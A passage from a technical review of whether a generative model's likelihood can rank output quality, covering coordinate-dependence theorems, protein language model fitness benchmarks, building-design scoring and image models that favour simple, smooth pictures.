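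| Recorded quantity | Density at x = 0.9 | Density at x = 0.3 | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | tie |
| x⁴ | 0.62 | 5.56 | 0.3 |

The outputs and their probabilities stay the same, but their densities change. The fourth power squeezes the region around 0.3 into a much narrower interval than the region around 0.9, so probability becomes denser around 0.3. The maximum moves from x = 1 on the original scale to x = 0 on the last one, so a generator trained only to maximise the density would learn to produce x = 0 instead of x = 1. Changing from metres to feet doesn't affect how outputs rank, because it stretches every region equally and shifts all log-densities by the same constant.

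Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a change of coordinates can reverse the density ranking of any two outputs. Suppose a density is positive everywhere on a convex region, and s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number. By their first theorem, some continuous, invertible change of coordinates makes the density at each output x exactly s(x), so s can be chosen to rank the two outputs in either order.

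The proof changes only one coordinate, stretching it at the rate p(x)/s(x). The new density is the old density divided by this rate, which is p(x) ÷ [p(x)/s(x)] = s(x).

Density still depends on the choice of coordinates even when the shape of the distribution is fixed. Le Lan and Dinh prove in their second theorem that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two interior points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. Suppose a model converts pictures into codes that follow a standard Gaussian. Another equally valid conversion could swap the positions of a good picture and a bad one, and the codes would still follow the same Gaussian.

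These theorems show that misleading coordinates exist, but not that pixels or any other common format are misleading. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design a format to defeat density methods. But formats still reflect arbitrary decisions, such as how a camera processes light or how software shrinks an image. A ranking by density therefore depends on those decisions, and on whether the developer scores pixels or, as STARFlow does, a compressed code.

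The theorem does not apply to discrete probabilities. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, and renumbering the tokens does not change those probabilities. Similarly, saving an image in a different lossless format does not change its probability under a model of images whose pixels take 256 whole-number values.

The ranking can still depend on what counts as one output. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.4, "no" with 0.3 and "nope" with 0.3, "yes" is the most probable wording, but the most probable meaning is no. Le Lan and Dinh list how text is split into tokens, and even which language is used, among the decisions that can affect the ranking. In the coin example, likewise, all heads is the most probable sequence, but 600 is the most probable number of heads.

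A density ratio avoids the coordinate problem because a change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, the developer then has to choose the second distribution.

### Ranking ordinary outputs and searching for the maximum

These arguments leave open the possibility that the mode is good, and Yoshida and colleagues give an example in which it is better than the samples. In their example, all good 100-word stories are equally likely, and each word is then misspelled with probability 1/10. A perfect model of these stories would produce ten errors per story on average, and only about one story in 38,000 would have none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) Yet the most probable individual stories have no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong.

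Noise therefore spoils a model's samples when it takes many forms, and the model's most probable output when it takes few. Yoshida and colleagues also found that if the output length was fixed and long enough for a full sentence, a translation model's most probable output was nearly always fluent and relevant, even where its most probable output of any length was empty.

The mode also matters less when the scoring model only ranks outputs that a generator has already produced, because best-of-n selection moves the output toward the mode but leaves it far short. If the 0.6 coin generates the candidates, the most probable of 10 sequences has about 624 heads on average. The most probable of 1,000 has about 650, and the most probable of a million has only about 675.

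Even among ordinary samples, chance variation in likelihood can hide a difference in quality. The log-probabilities of two random sequences from this coin typically differ by about 13 bits, although neither sequence is better. Suppose outputs vary by this much for reasons unrelated to quality, and a defect makes an output 8 times less probable, which lowers its log-probability by 3 bits. Likelihood ranking would then favour the output without the defect only about 59% of the time. If the defect lowered the log-probability by 30 bits, the figure would be about 99%. Likelihood can therefore be a reliable signal of gross errors but a poor signal of small ones.

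Reinforcement learning can push outputs much further towards the mode than selection can, because it changes what the generator produces. In the coin example, the generator would produce only the mode without a penalty or an entropy term. Even with a KL penalty towards the original coin, it produces heads 69% of the time with β = 1 and 99% of the time with β = 0.1.

A search can also find outputs that no test set contained. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered image models towards high density and obtained cartoon-like and blurred pictures that ordinary sampling did not return. Theis thinks it is much harder to withstand this kind of optimisation than to detect unrealistic images, because a detector has to recognise a limited set of flaws, while a training objective has to penalise every unrealistic output the search might find.

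## Ranking tests with a known better output: building designs and proteins

The coin arithmetic suggests that likelihood ranking should catch gross errors and miss small ones. To test this, researchers need pairs of outputs whose better member they know from some other source. Alam and colleagues built such pairs for building designs by making one member partly random. For proteins, laboratory measurements show which of two variants works better. (Similar tests of language models' answers come up later, with learned reward models.)

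### Building designs

Alam and colleagues studied volumetric design, the early stage when an architect decides a building's overall shape and where its main rooms go. Collecting thousands of real designs would have cost too much, so they worked with architects to write a program that produces the exemplars. The program places elevators symmetrically, puts stairs, restrooms and mechanical rooms around them, connects these with corridors and copies the layout to every floor. It then adds a lobby and offices, keeping them as rectangular as possible, until the building has the required floor area and mix of rooms.

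Each design is a sequence of steps that fill a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells. The program generated 10,000 sequences of 100 to 810 steps. After removing the very short ones, the researchers split the remaining 7,296 into 6,612 for training and 684 for testing. They also thinned each sequence to at most 82 snapshots of the growing building.

The scoring model has two parts. The first is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which learned to predict each snapshot from the earlier ones. It turns each snapshot into a code of 2,048 numbers, and the code for the finished building can carry information about the whole sequence. The researchers froze the transformer and trained the second part, a normalizing flow called Real NVP, on the codes for finished buildings. The score is the flow's log-likelihood for a building's code, so it depends on how the transformer encodes the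 building.

To make a rival design, the researchers let the program choose the first H steps and then took random actions. At H = 0 the whole rival is random, while at H = 400 it is close to the program's own design. They made 684 rivals for each of five values of H. The scoring model ranked the program's designs above the completely random ones almost 90% of the time. Accuracy fell almost linearly as H increased, to about 60% at H = 400.

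Part of this fall may come from the test itself. If the program needs fewer than 400 steps to finish a building, the random actions can do little or no damage, and the two designs may be nearly identical. Even a perfect judge could then do little better than guess. Alam and colleagues also attribute the low figure to how similar the designs are. They did not measure the difference in quality directly, and H is only a rough measure of it.

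A second transformer, which learned to reconstruct each snapshot instead of predicting the next one, reached about 85% against random designs and was slightly less accurate overall. A variational autoencoder did much worse than either, but it was a weak baseline because it ranked designs by how close their codes were to the centre of a standard Gaussian. In high dimensions, the codes nearest the centre are atypical. The comparison doesn't show how well a variational autoencoder would rank designs by its evidence lower bound.

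The "expert" in this study is a program, and no person rated any design. Alam and colleagues explain that the preferred design is the more realistic one, which in practice means the one more like the program's output. If a random change improved a building, the test would still count the program's version as better. The study also lacks a simple baseline, such as checking whether the elevators line up from floor to floor, which might separate random buildings from orderly ones without any density model.

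The researchers also used the transformer to complete unfinished designs. When the starting point came from the test set, the completed buildings had a plausible structure but some rooms were the wrong type, so the transformer had evidently learned the overall form better than the details. The researchers did not use the score as a reward for training a generator, leaving that to future work.

### How a protein model ranks mutants

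A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. A protein language model learns from the sequences of natural proteins, so its exemplars have survived evolution. Researchers test its rankings with deep mutational scans, in which biologists make many mutants of one protein, the wild type, and measure a property of each, such as its stability or how strongly it binds to another molecule. They call the measured property the mutant's fitness.

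Many protein models learn by predicting hidden residues from the rest of the chain. These masked models do not provide an exact log-likelihood for a whole sequence, but they can compare a mutant with the wild type at the positions where the two differ. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, give the usual formula for a mutant x′ of the wild type x:

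score(x′) = Σ [log P(x′ₜ | x₋ₜ) − log P(xₜ | x₋ₜ)]

The sum runs over the changed positions t, and x₋ₜ is the sequence with residue t hidden. Suppose that at one position the model gives the original residue a probability of 0.6, a chemically similar one 0.2 and a very different one 0.001. The mutation to the similar residue scores log(0.2/0.6) = −1.1 and the mutation to the different one scores log(0.001/0.6) = −6.4, so the first ranks higher.

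This setting favours likelihood ranking because the mutants all have the same length and share nearly all their residues, which removes much of the variation unrelated to quality. But the formula adds the effects of separate mutations, so it cannot account for two mutations that are harmful alone but harmless together.

### Likelihood compared with measurements

The standard benchmark, ProteinGym, contains 217 scans covering about 2.5 million mutants. Its main measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. It averages the correlations first over scans of the same protein and then over five types of property, so that heavily studied proteins do not dominate.

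The last column of the table roughly converts these correlations into the kind of accuracy that Alam and colleagues reported. The conversion assumes that the scores and measurements together follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Under that assumption, a correlation of 0.41 means that the better of two random mutants gets the higher score about 64% of the time.

| Model | Information used | Spearman correlation | Random pairs ranked correctly |
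|---|---|---|---|
| ESM C 6B | Sequence likelihood | 0.409 | about 64% |
| ESM-2 650M | Sequence likelihood | 0.414 | about 64% |
| DPLM-3B | Sequence likelihood | 0.423 | about 64% |
| VenusREM2 | Likelihood, related proteins and structure | 0.556 | about 69% |
| Kermut | Measurements of other mutants | 0.657 | about 74% |

The first three rows come from *HyPLM Technical Report* (Lin, Zhou and Zhou, 2026), which compares 29 protein models. Bigger models did not rank mutants better. The report's own model, with 650 million parameters, scored 0.409. This was not statistically significantly different from the scores of three models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, although those models used 6 to 83 times as much computing power in training.

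Models that predicted natural proteins better did not necessarily rank mutants better, either. On proteins held out from the authors' training data, ESM C 6B had an average negative log-likelihood of 1.41 per hidden residue, compared with 1.82 for ESM-2 650M. Despite this large improvement, the two models ranked mutants with about the same accuracy.

Additional evidence about the protein helps more. In *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction*, Tan, Tian and colleagues (2026) combined models' scores with counts of the amino acids that related proteins have at each position. They also subtracted part of each model's general preference for certain amino acids, which reflects the make-up of its training data, and adjusted for the protein's structure. These changes raised the ProteinGym scores of all 71 model configurations they tested, by 0.068 on average. Their best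 system, VenusREM2, combines six models that already use structural information. Without the changes, those six models together scored about 0.525, which accounts for most of VenusREM2's lead over the sequence-only models.

Kermut's result comes from *Can Tabular In-Context Learners Generalize to Biomolecular Property Prediction?* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the other models in the table, Kermut learns from measured mutants of the same protein to predict the rest. The accuracy of such models depends on how similar the training and test mutants are. Guan and colleagues' best model reached 0.78 when they chose the test mutants at random, but 0.57 when they held out whole stretches of the protein.

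Guan and colleagues also tried very small training sets. With 8 measurements per protein, their best predictor averaged 0.36, less than likelihood achieves without any measurements. With 64, it averaged 0.54. Likelihood is therefore roughly as informative as a few dozen measurements or fewer. The comparison is inexact because they averaged the scans differently from the official benchmark and chose training mutants that covered the range of measured values.

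A single likelihood is also used to score many different properties. ESM-2 650M's correlation is 0.52 for stability but 0.34 for binding. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) argues that a model's internal representation of a mutation contains more information than its likelihood, which reduces that information to a single score that is the same for every assay. On the scans in its comparison, the best method without measurements averaged 0.597, while a predictor that used the internal representation and measurements of 5% of the mutants averaged 0.686.

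Measurements can also improve the likelihood. *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* describes a model tuned by treating stability measurements as preferences. Its rankings improved even for protein families absent from the tuning data.

### When the starting protein is too likely or too unlikely

Likelihood ranks the mutants of some proteins much better than those of others. Gordon and colleagues found that the likelihood of the wild type helps predict which proteins' mutants will be ranked well. They measured it by hiding each residue in turn and averaging the log-probabilities the model gave to the correct residues.

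Doing this directly requires one run of the model per residue, so they derived a shortcut from how the models are trained. In training, the model must also predict some residues that are not hidden, half of which are genuine and half random replacements. If the model would give a residue probability p when it is hidden, it should give the same residue probability ½ + ½p when it is visible. Rearranging gives p = 2 × (visible probability) − 1, which needs only one run for the whole protein. On 7,545 proteins, the shortcut's results had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with those of the direct method.

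Across ProteinGym's 217 scans, rankings were poor when the wild type had a low likelihood, improved as that likelihood rose, and worsened again when it was very high. This second decline was clearest in the largest models. In the ESM-2 family, average accuracy fell above 650 million parameters.

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same rise and fall in a wider range of models, using 154 of the scans. Accuracy peaked when the average negative log-likelihood was about 1.2 per residue, or a typical probability of 0.3 for the correct residue. At that level, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well.

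The extremes are harmful because a ranking needs mutations to have different scores. If a model gives all 20 amino acids the same probability at every position, every mutation scores zero. If it instead gives the original residue a probability of nearly one everywhere, every mutation scores very low, and the ranking depends on how the model divides the tiny remaining probability among the other 19 amino acids.

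Both problems appeared with the human protein PTEN. About 20% of its mutations are clearly harmful, and most of the others do little. The smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, gave most mutations scores near zero, while the largest, with 15 billion, gave most of them very low scores. For both models, the correlation between scores and measured effects on cell growth was below 0.3. A model with 150 million parameters separated the two groups of mutations, and its correlation was 0.55.

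A wild type's likelihood depends partly on things unrelated to how well the protein works. Gordon and colleagues estimated which training sequences raised the likelihood of four well-known proteins, and found that close relatives were among the most influential. A protein can therefore have a high likelihood because biologists have sequenced many of its relatives. Likelihood also varies with the random choices made during training. Hou and colleagues compared five models that differed only in those choices. For about 10% of proteins, the models' average negative log-likelihoods differed by more than 0.5, and for one protein they ranged from 1.1 to 2.3.

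A model's ranking can still be accurate when the likelihood is very high. Hou and colleagues compared ESM-2's probabilities at each position with those of EVE, a model trained separately on each protein's relatives. The largest ESM-2 model's correlation with the measurements averaged 0.47 where its probabilities agreed well with EVE's and 0.23 where they agreed poorly. It still averaged 0.43 on the eight scans where the protein had a very high likelihood and agreement was good. They therefore recommend checking a model's probabilities against a protein's relatives before relying on the model's ranking. Large models also remain useful for viral proteins, which are rare in the training data and so have not reached the likelihoods at which accuracy declines.

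Gordon and colleagues tried to improve predictions for proteins with low log-likelihoods by training ESM-2 650M further on up to 1,000 of the wild type's closest relatives. The benchmark score, 0.419 without this training, fell to 0.377 when they applied it to every protein and rose to 0.443 when they applied it only to proteins with an average log-likelihood below −1.4. They chose that cutoff from 11 candidates using the same 217 scans, so the gain on new proteins may be smaller.

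Mutational scans cannot reveal every failure, because their candidates all resemble a natural protein. In *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025) gave ESM-2 random strings of amino acids, each written twice in a row. The model predicted nearly every hidden residue with almost complete certainty by copying it from the other half. When the researchers changed one residue in the second copy of a real protein segment, the prediction for the matching position in the first copy changed with it.

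A meaningless sequence repeated twice can therefore score better than a working protein. This matters little when ranking point mutants, but a generator trained to maximise likelihood could learn to produce such repeats. The effect depends on the network's design. In a convolutional model, which mainly combines information from nearby positions, predictions were nearly certain only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 residues.

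### Large and small differences

Hou and colleagues split the protein task into a coarse part, identifying the positions where mutations do the most damage on average, and a fine part, ranking the 19 possible replacements at a single position. All the models did substantially better on the coarse part. On the fine part, no model in ProteinGym had an average correlation above 0.3, which corresponds to ranking about 60% of pairs correctly. Some of the gap may come from measurement noise, which partly cancels out when researchers average over 19 mutations but not when they compare individual ones.

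The building study also suggests this, since accuracy fell as the rival designs became more similar to the program's. The protein studies did not sort pairs by how far apart their measurements were, so they have no result directly comparable to the fall from 90% to 60%.

Close cases are difficult for models that learn from measurements as well as for likelihood. *TriFit* (2026) describes a model that classifies mutants as functional or damaged, and its accuracy dropped at positions where some mutations were harmful and others were not. For proteins, though, Kermut's higher score shows that measurements contain useful information that sequence likelihood misses. Alam and colleagues did not train a comparable model on labelled building designs, so nobody knows how much better than 60% a scorer could do at H = 400.

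Likelihood can also miss large differences. The largest ESM-2 model did a poor job of ranking PTEN mutations, even though the harmful ones differ clearly from the harmless ones in laboratory tests.

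## Image experiments: likelihood favours simple pictures

Two photographs can differ far more than two mutants of one protein, which are nearly identical, and one photograph can contain much more detail than the other. In image experiments, the amount of detail has often affected the log-likelihood more than the picture's subject or quality.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, credit Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2016) with showing that a model's high likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for good-looking samples. To see why it is not sufficient, suppose a generator draws 1% of its pictures from an excellent density model and produces static the rest of the time. It still gives every real photograph at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most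 log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. That difference is tiny compared with the negative log-likelihood of a small colour photograph, which is about 10,000 bits. High likelihood is not necessary either, because a model that memorised its training pictures would produce perfect samples but give new photographs a very low likelihood.

That result compares models' scores on the same pictures, whereas likelihood ranking compares different pictures' scores under one model. Nalisnick and colleagues found that such rankings can also be badly wrong.

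### House numbers and a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score CIFAR-10 test images and photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They repeated the experiment with a flow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST).

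The image experiments measure likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training set | Training images | Test images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.39 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
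| FashionMNIST | 2.90 | 2.96 | 1.83 (digits) |

Both models gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their own training images. For CIFAR-10, the gap between house numbers and test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per picture. The whole distribution of scores for house numbers was shifted towards higher likelihood, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers. If a developer used CIFAR-10 as exemplars, ranking by likelihood would therefore usually place a house number above a new photograph of a dog.

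An autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder gave the same result. Nalisnick and colleagues saw it again when they tested house numbers on flows trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs. But a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 flow, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

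The researchers tried several ways to remove the effect. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows changed almost nothing, and stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers scored higher throughout. A flow's log-likelihood has two terms, the density of the code z and the correction for stretching. House numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the first and much higher on the second. But when they rebuilt the flow so that the correction was the same for every picture, house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

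They traced this to variance. In one dimension, a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ² has the log-density c − x²/(2σ²), where c is a constant. If data with variance v are also centred on zero, their average log-density is c − v/(2σ²), so less varied data score higher. House numbers and CIFAR-10 images have similar average brightness at each pixel, but house numbers vary less. Adding up the pixel variances in each of the three colour channels gives 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. For the rebuilt flow, the average log-likelihood of house numbers then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by approximately

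(1/2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The α values depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the codes. Because the α values are squared, no choice of weights can make the expression negative. The derivation is a rough approximation around the average picture, but the researchers could test its prediction that lower variance raises likelihood. When they reduced the variance by moving every pixel closer to mid-grey, the likelihood of both sets rose.

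### Searching for the most likely pictures

Nalisnick and colleagues scored existing pictures, while Karczewski and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the most likely pictures under a diffusion model. A diffusion model usually adds a little fresh randomness at each denoising step. Their high-density sampler does this only until the noise falls to a chosen threshold, then follows just the deterministic part of each step to a finished picture.

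If the training data were Gaussian, this path would end almost exactly at the most likely finished picture given the half-finished one at the threshold. For real images, it is only an approximation. The researchers also derived an equation for the exact path, but each step would take far more computation than running the network once: at least 6,000 times as much for CIFAR-10 images and about 400,000 times as much for 256 × 256-pixel images.

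The approximation worked well enough that, for each of several half-finished CIFAR-10 images, none of 512 ordinary completions was more likely than the sampler's picture. On a model of human faces, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension, while the sampler reached −2.58 with one threshold and −4.01 with a lower one. Lower values mean higher likelihood, and they can be negative because a density can exceed one. The difference between 1.01 and −4.01 amounts to nearly a million bits per picture.

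Dropping the randomness at a high noise level gave blank images. A moderate level gave cartoon-like drawings, even though the training sets contained no cartoons, and a low level gave blurry pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved similarly, although it works on a compressed code and was prompted for a photo.

To test the role of detail, the researchers blurred photographs of faces. They used 192 photographs at each of seven blur strengths, including no blur, for a total of 1,344 images. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across these images, log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with simplicity, as measured by PNG file size. This correlation is probably higher than it would be for ordinary outputs, because the heavy blurring created a far wider range of detail than a generator's candidates would normally have. Karczewski and colleagues also cite a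 2024 experiment by Ben-Hamu and colleagues in which pasting a grey patch onto a picture increased its likelihood under a flow model.

### Density as a control for detail

*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), a later paper by the same group, looks at less extreme pictures. It reports that among ordinary samples, those with higher density look smoother and have less texture. Very low densities produce broken images, and very high ones produce sketches or blurs. The paper therefore treats density as a setting that users can adjust rather than something to maximise.

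Their method, density guidance, lets the user choose a quantile q. A q of 0.99 asks for a picture whose density is higher than that of about 99% of samples. At each denoising step the model computes the score, which here means the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. The method multiplies the score by

η = 1 + √(2D) Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ × score‖²

D is the number of values in the picture, σ is the current noise level, and Φ⁻¹ converts the quantile into a number of standard deviations. At q = 0.5, the factor η is 1, so the score is unchanged. Early in denoising, the denominator is roughly D. For a picture with 3,072 values and q = 0.99, η is then about 1.06, so strengthening the score by around 6% is enough to move a typical picture to the smooth end of the normal range. The model already computes the score, so the method needs no extra computation. The researchers say that it changes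 detail without harming quality, but they support this mainly with sample pictures.

An older technique, shrinking the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, has a similar effect. The picture keeps the same content but has less detail. Karczewski and colleagues derived a condition under which shrinking the noise is certain to raise the picture's density. The condition held for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those they tested in an ImageNet model.

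They also measured the link between density and file size on images without added blur. For the ImageNet model, the correlation between negative log-density and PNG size peaked at 84% when they scored the images with a moderate amount of noise mixed in, and was weaker with almost none. Density also varied a lot by subject, and pictures of foxes and of whistles had clearly different distributions, so a developer who ranks pictures of different subjects together may end up favouring some subjects over others. Even for a single subject, ranking by likelihood will tend to choose the smoother picture, which is the wrong choice for a user who wants fine texture.

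### Keeping the most likely 10,000 images

Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, tested likelihood as a filter. They generated 12,000 images with ADM, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, and kept the 10,000 with the highest likelihood. They compared these with 10,000 images chosen at random and with the images that several rival methods selected.

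Two of the competing methods, BayesDiff and aleatoric uncertainty, use pixels to estimate the model's uncertainty about each picture. Realism and rarity compare each picture with real ones, using features from an image classifier. The paper's own method, generative uncertainty, makes small random changes to the last layer of the diffusion model, regenerates the picture five times from the same starting noise, and measures how much the result changes using features from CLIP, a network that relates images to text.

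FID measures how far the selected images, as a group, are from real images in their features, so lower is better. Precision is the percentage of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real ones. Recall is the percentage of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones, so it measures variety.

| Selection rule | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 58.90 | 70.68 |
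| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | 58.23 | 70.45 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 11.39 | 58.82 | 70.70 |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 58.80 | 70.62 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 61.26 | 69.60 |
| Rarity | 10.09 | 64.99 | 67.73 |
| Realism | 9.76 | 67.95 | 66.32 |
| Generative uncertainty and realism | 9.54 | 66.41 | 67.04 |

Choosing by likelihood gave a worse FID than choosing at random, and the difference is much larger than the variation between runs. The differences in precision and recall are small and may be noise. The 25 most likely images were mostly simple pictures with clean backgrounds, and they were not especially good.

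The test was mild because each rule removed only a sixth of the images. It also mixed images from 1,000 classes, so the likelihood rule may have removed classes with cluttered scenes, and ranking within each class might have worked better. People did not rate the images. Realism has an advantage in this comparison because it and precision both depend on how close a picture's features are to those of real images. These limitations don't change the main result that likelihood did not help remove bad pictures from a realistic batch.

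### Why simple pictures score so high

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and most of them are compatible.

One explanation is that the most likely pictures may lie outside the typical set, so a good model almost never produces them, just as a coin almost never produces the all-heads sequence. The blank images and cartoons from the high-density sampler fit this view. But typicality alone does not explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles gives any noticeable density to pictures of house numbers.

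Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) attribute this to local pixel patterns. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph, so a model can predict much of a picture without recognising what it shows. The figures from Nalisnick and colleagues fit this explanation well. A code that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely needs 8 bits per dimension. For new images of house numbers, a flow trained on house numbers needs 2.06 bits, and the flow trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, needs 2.39. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore achieves about 94% of the reduction that comes from training on house numbers. Smooth pictures benefit most from these shared patterns, because their pixels are easiest to predict from their neighbours.

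Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) found an even clearer case in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*. They scored several kinds of image with DenseFlow, which had the best likelihoods on ImageNet at the time. The negative log-likelihood was 3.4 for real photographs, 2.5 for artistic renditions of objects and 1.2 for sketches, so sketches had the highest likelihood of the three despite being rare in the training data. Using a better flow did not remove the preference for simple pictures.

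Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to model error. If the training distribution contains no house numbers, a perfect model would give them a probability of zero, so any model that ranks them first must be wrong. The same flows allow a rough estimate of the size of that error. The CIFAR-10 flow needs about 1,020 more bits to encode a house number than the flow trained on house numbers does. If the second flow describes house numbers accurately, the CIFAR-10 flow behaves as though it assigned them a total probability of about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ (roughly 10⁻³⁰⁷). It would practically never generate one, yet it gives each house number a higher likelihood than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

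The error can be this small because house numbers are simple. The flow trained on them needs about 6,300 bits per image, whereas the CIFAR-10 flow needs about 10,600 per CIFAR-10 photograph. To rank house numbers below the average photograph, the CIFAR-10 flow would have to reduce their share of the probability below about 2⁻⁴³⁰⁰. Maximum likelihood training does almost nothing to reduce it that far, because moving their 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ share elsewhere would not measurably raise the likelihood of the training images.

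The last explanation concerns local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which a picture can change slightly and still look like the data. A photograph of gravel can change in far more ways than a photograph of a wall. Suppose that pictures near x can vary in d directions out of D, and that a small amount of noise of size σ spreads them into the other directions. The log-density near x is then about

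(D − d) log(1/σ) + constant

With σ = 0.01, each direction in which the picture cannot vary adds 4.6 to the log-density. The frequency of this type of picture affects only the constant, so a simple type can score highly even if it is rare.

Karczewski and colleagues use this idea to explain the cartoons and blurry images, with file size as a stand-in for intrinsic dimension, but their later results complicate the explanation. They estimated intrinsic dimension using FLIPD, a method from Kamkari and colleagues (2024) that relies on a diffusion model. The estimates had a correlation of only 29% with PNG size, compared with 84% for density. FLIPD may be inaccurate on that model, or file size may capture something other than intrinsic dimension. Either way, the evidence that likelihood is linked to compressibility is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of the link.

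### Correcting for simplicity

The most direct repair adds back the bits that a simple picture saves. If C(x) is the size of a picture in bits after ordinary compression, the corrected score is

log₂ p(x) + C(x)

This is a practical version of Theis's universal critic with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. Under the CIFAR-10 flow, a picture of one uniform colour has a log-likelihood of about −1,800 bits. If it compresses to 100 bits, its corrected score is −1,700. The average test photograph has a log-likelihood of about −10,600 bits. If it compresses to 12,000 bits, its corrected score is 1,400, which ranks it above the uniform picture.

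However, the correction may leave little information for ranking. A correlation of 97% means that file size accounts for about 94% of the variation in log-likelihood, and a correlation of 84% means about 71%. The rest could reflect quality, but it also includes the density model's errors and the compressor's quirks. Jazbec and colleagues did not test a corrected likelihood as a selection rule, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten a random choice.

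A typicality test instead rejects pictures whose log-likelihood is too far from the average in either direction. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applied this test to batches of images. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and batches of two, it flagged 42% of the house-number batches, 64% of the ImageNet batches and 1% of the CIFAR-10 batches. With batches of 10, it flagged every house-number and ImageNet batch and again 1% of the CIFAR-10 batches. Larger batches help because their average log-likelihood varies less.

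Likelihood ranking has to score pictures one at a time, and the test is weakest on single pictures. A developer could prefer whichever picture has a log-likelihood closer to the exemplars' average, which would rule out blank images and extreme blurs but could not separate a good picture from a bad one with the same amount of detail. Even with batches, the test had difficulty rejecting CIFAR-10 images under a flow trained on celebrity faces, because the likelihoods of the two sets overlapped. They overlapped less under an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, so the difficulty depends partly on the scoring model.

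The developer trains one density model on the exemplars and a second, background model on a broader set of images, then ranks pictures by the first model's log-likelihood minus the second's. Both models give smooth pictures a high likelihood, so most of that advantage should cancel. For house numbers, the CIFAR-10 flow's log-likelihood is about 1,020 bits lower than that of the flow trained on house numbers, so the difference correctly marks them as unlike CIFAR-10.

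The mathematics is encouraging when the second model matches the bad outputs. If p describes the exemplars exactly and q describes the bad outputs exactly, the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over the exemplars is KL(p ‖ q), which cannot be negative. Over the bad outputs it is −KL(q ‖ p), which cannot be positive. The average exemplar therefore never scores below the average bad output, which is the guarantee that raw likelihood lacks. But a developer seldom knows in advance what the bad outputs will look like. A background model trained on house numbers might be useless against cartoons, and where both models are inaccurate, their ratio can be very wrong. (Ratios also serve as rewards for training, which raises further problems.)

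Scoring in a learned feature space has the most direct evidence from images. Sehwag and colleagues first checked raw likelihood on 2,000 real ImageNet photographs and found that it correlated poorly with two standard measures of how many similar images lie nearby. They then fitted a Gaussian to the features that a classifier computes for each class. Their score for a picture x of class y is its negative log-likelihood under that Gaussian:

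H(x, y) = ½ [(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) + log det Σ + k log 2π]

Here f(x) is the list of k features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of that list for the class. This is still a density model, but pixel detail affects the score only if it changes the features. Unlike raw likelihood, H correlated with the two measures, and pictures with higher H looked like harder examples of their class.

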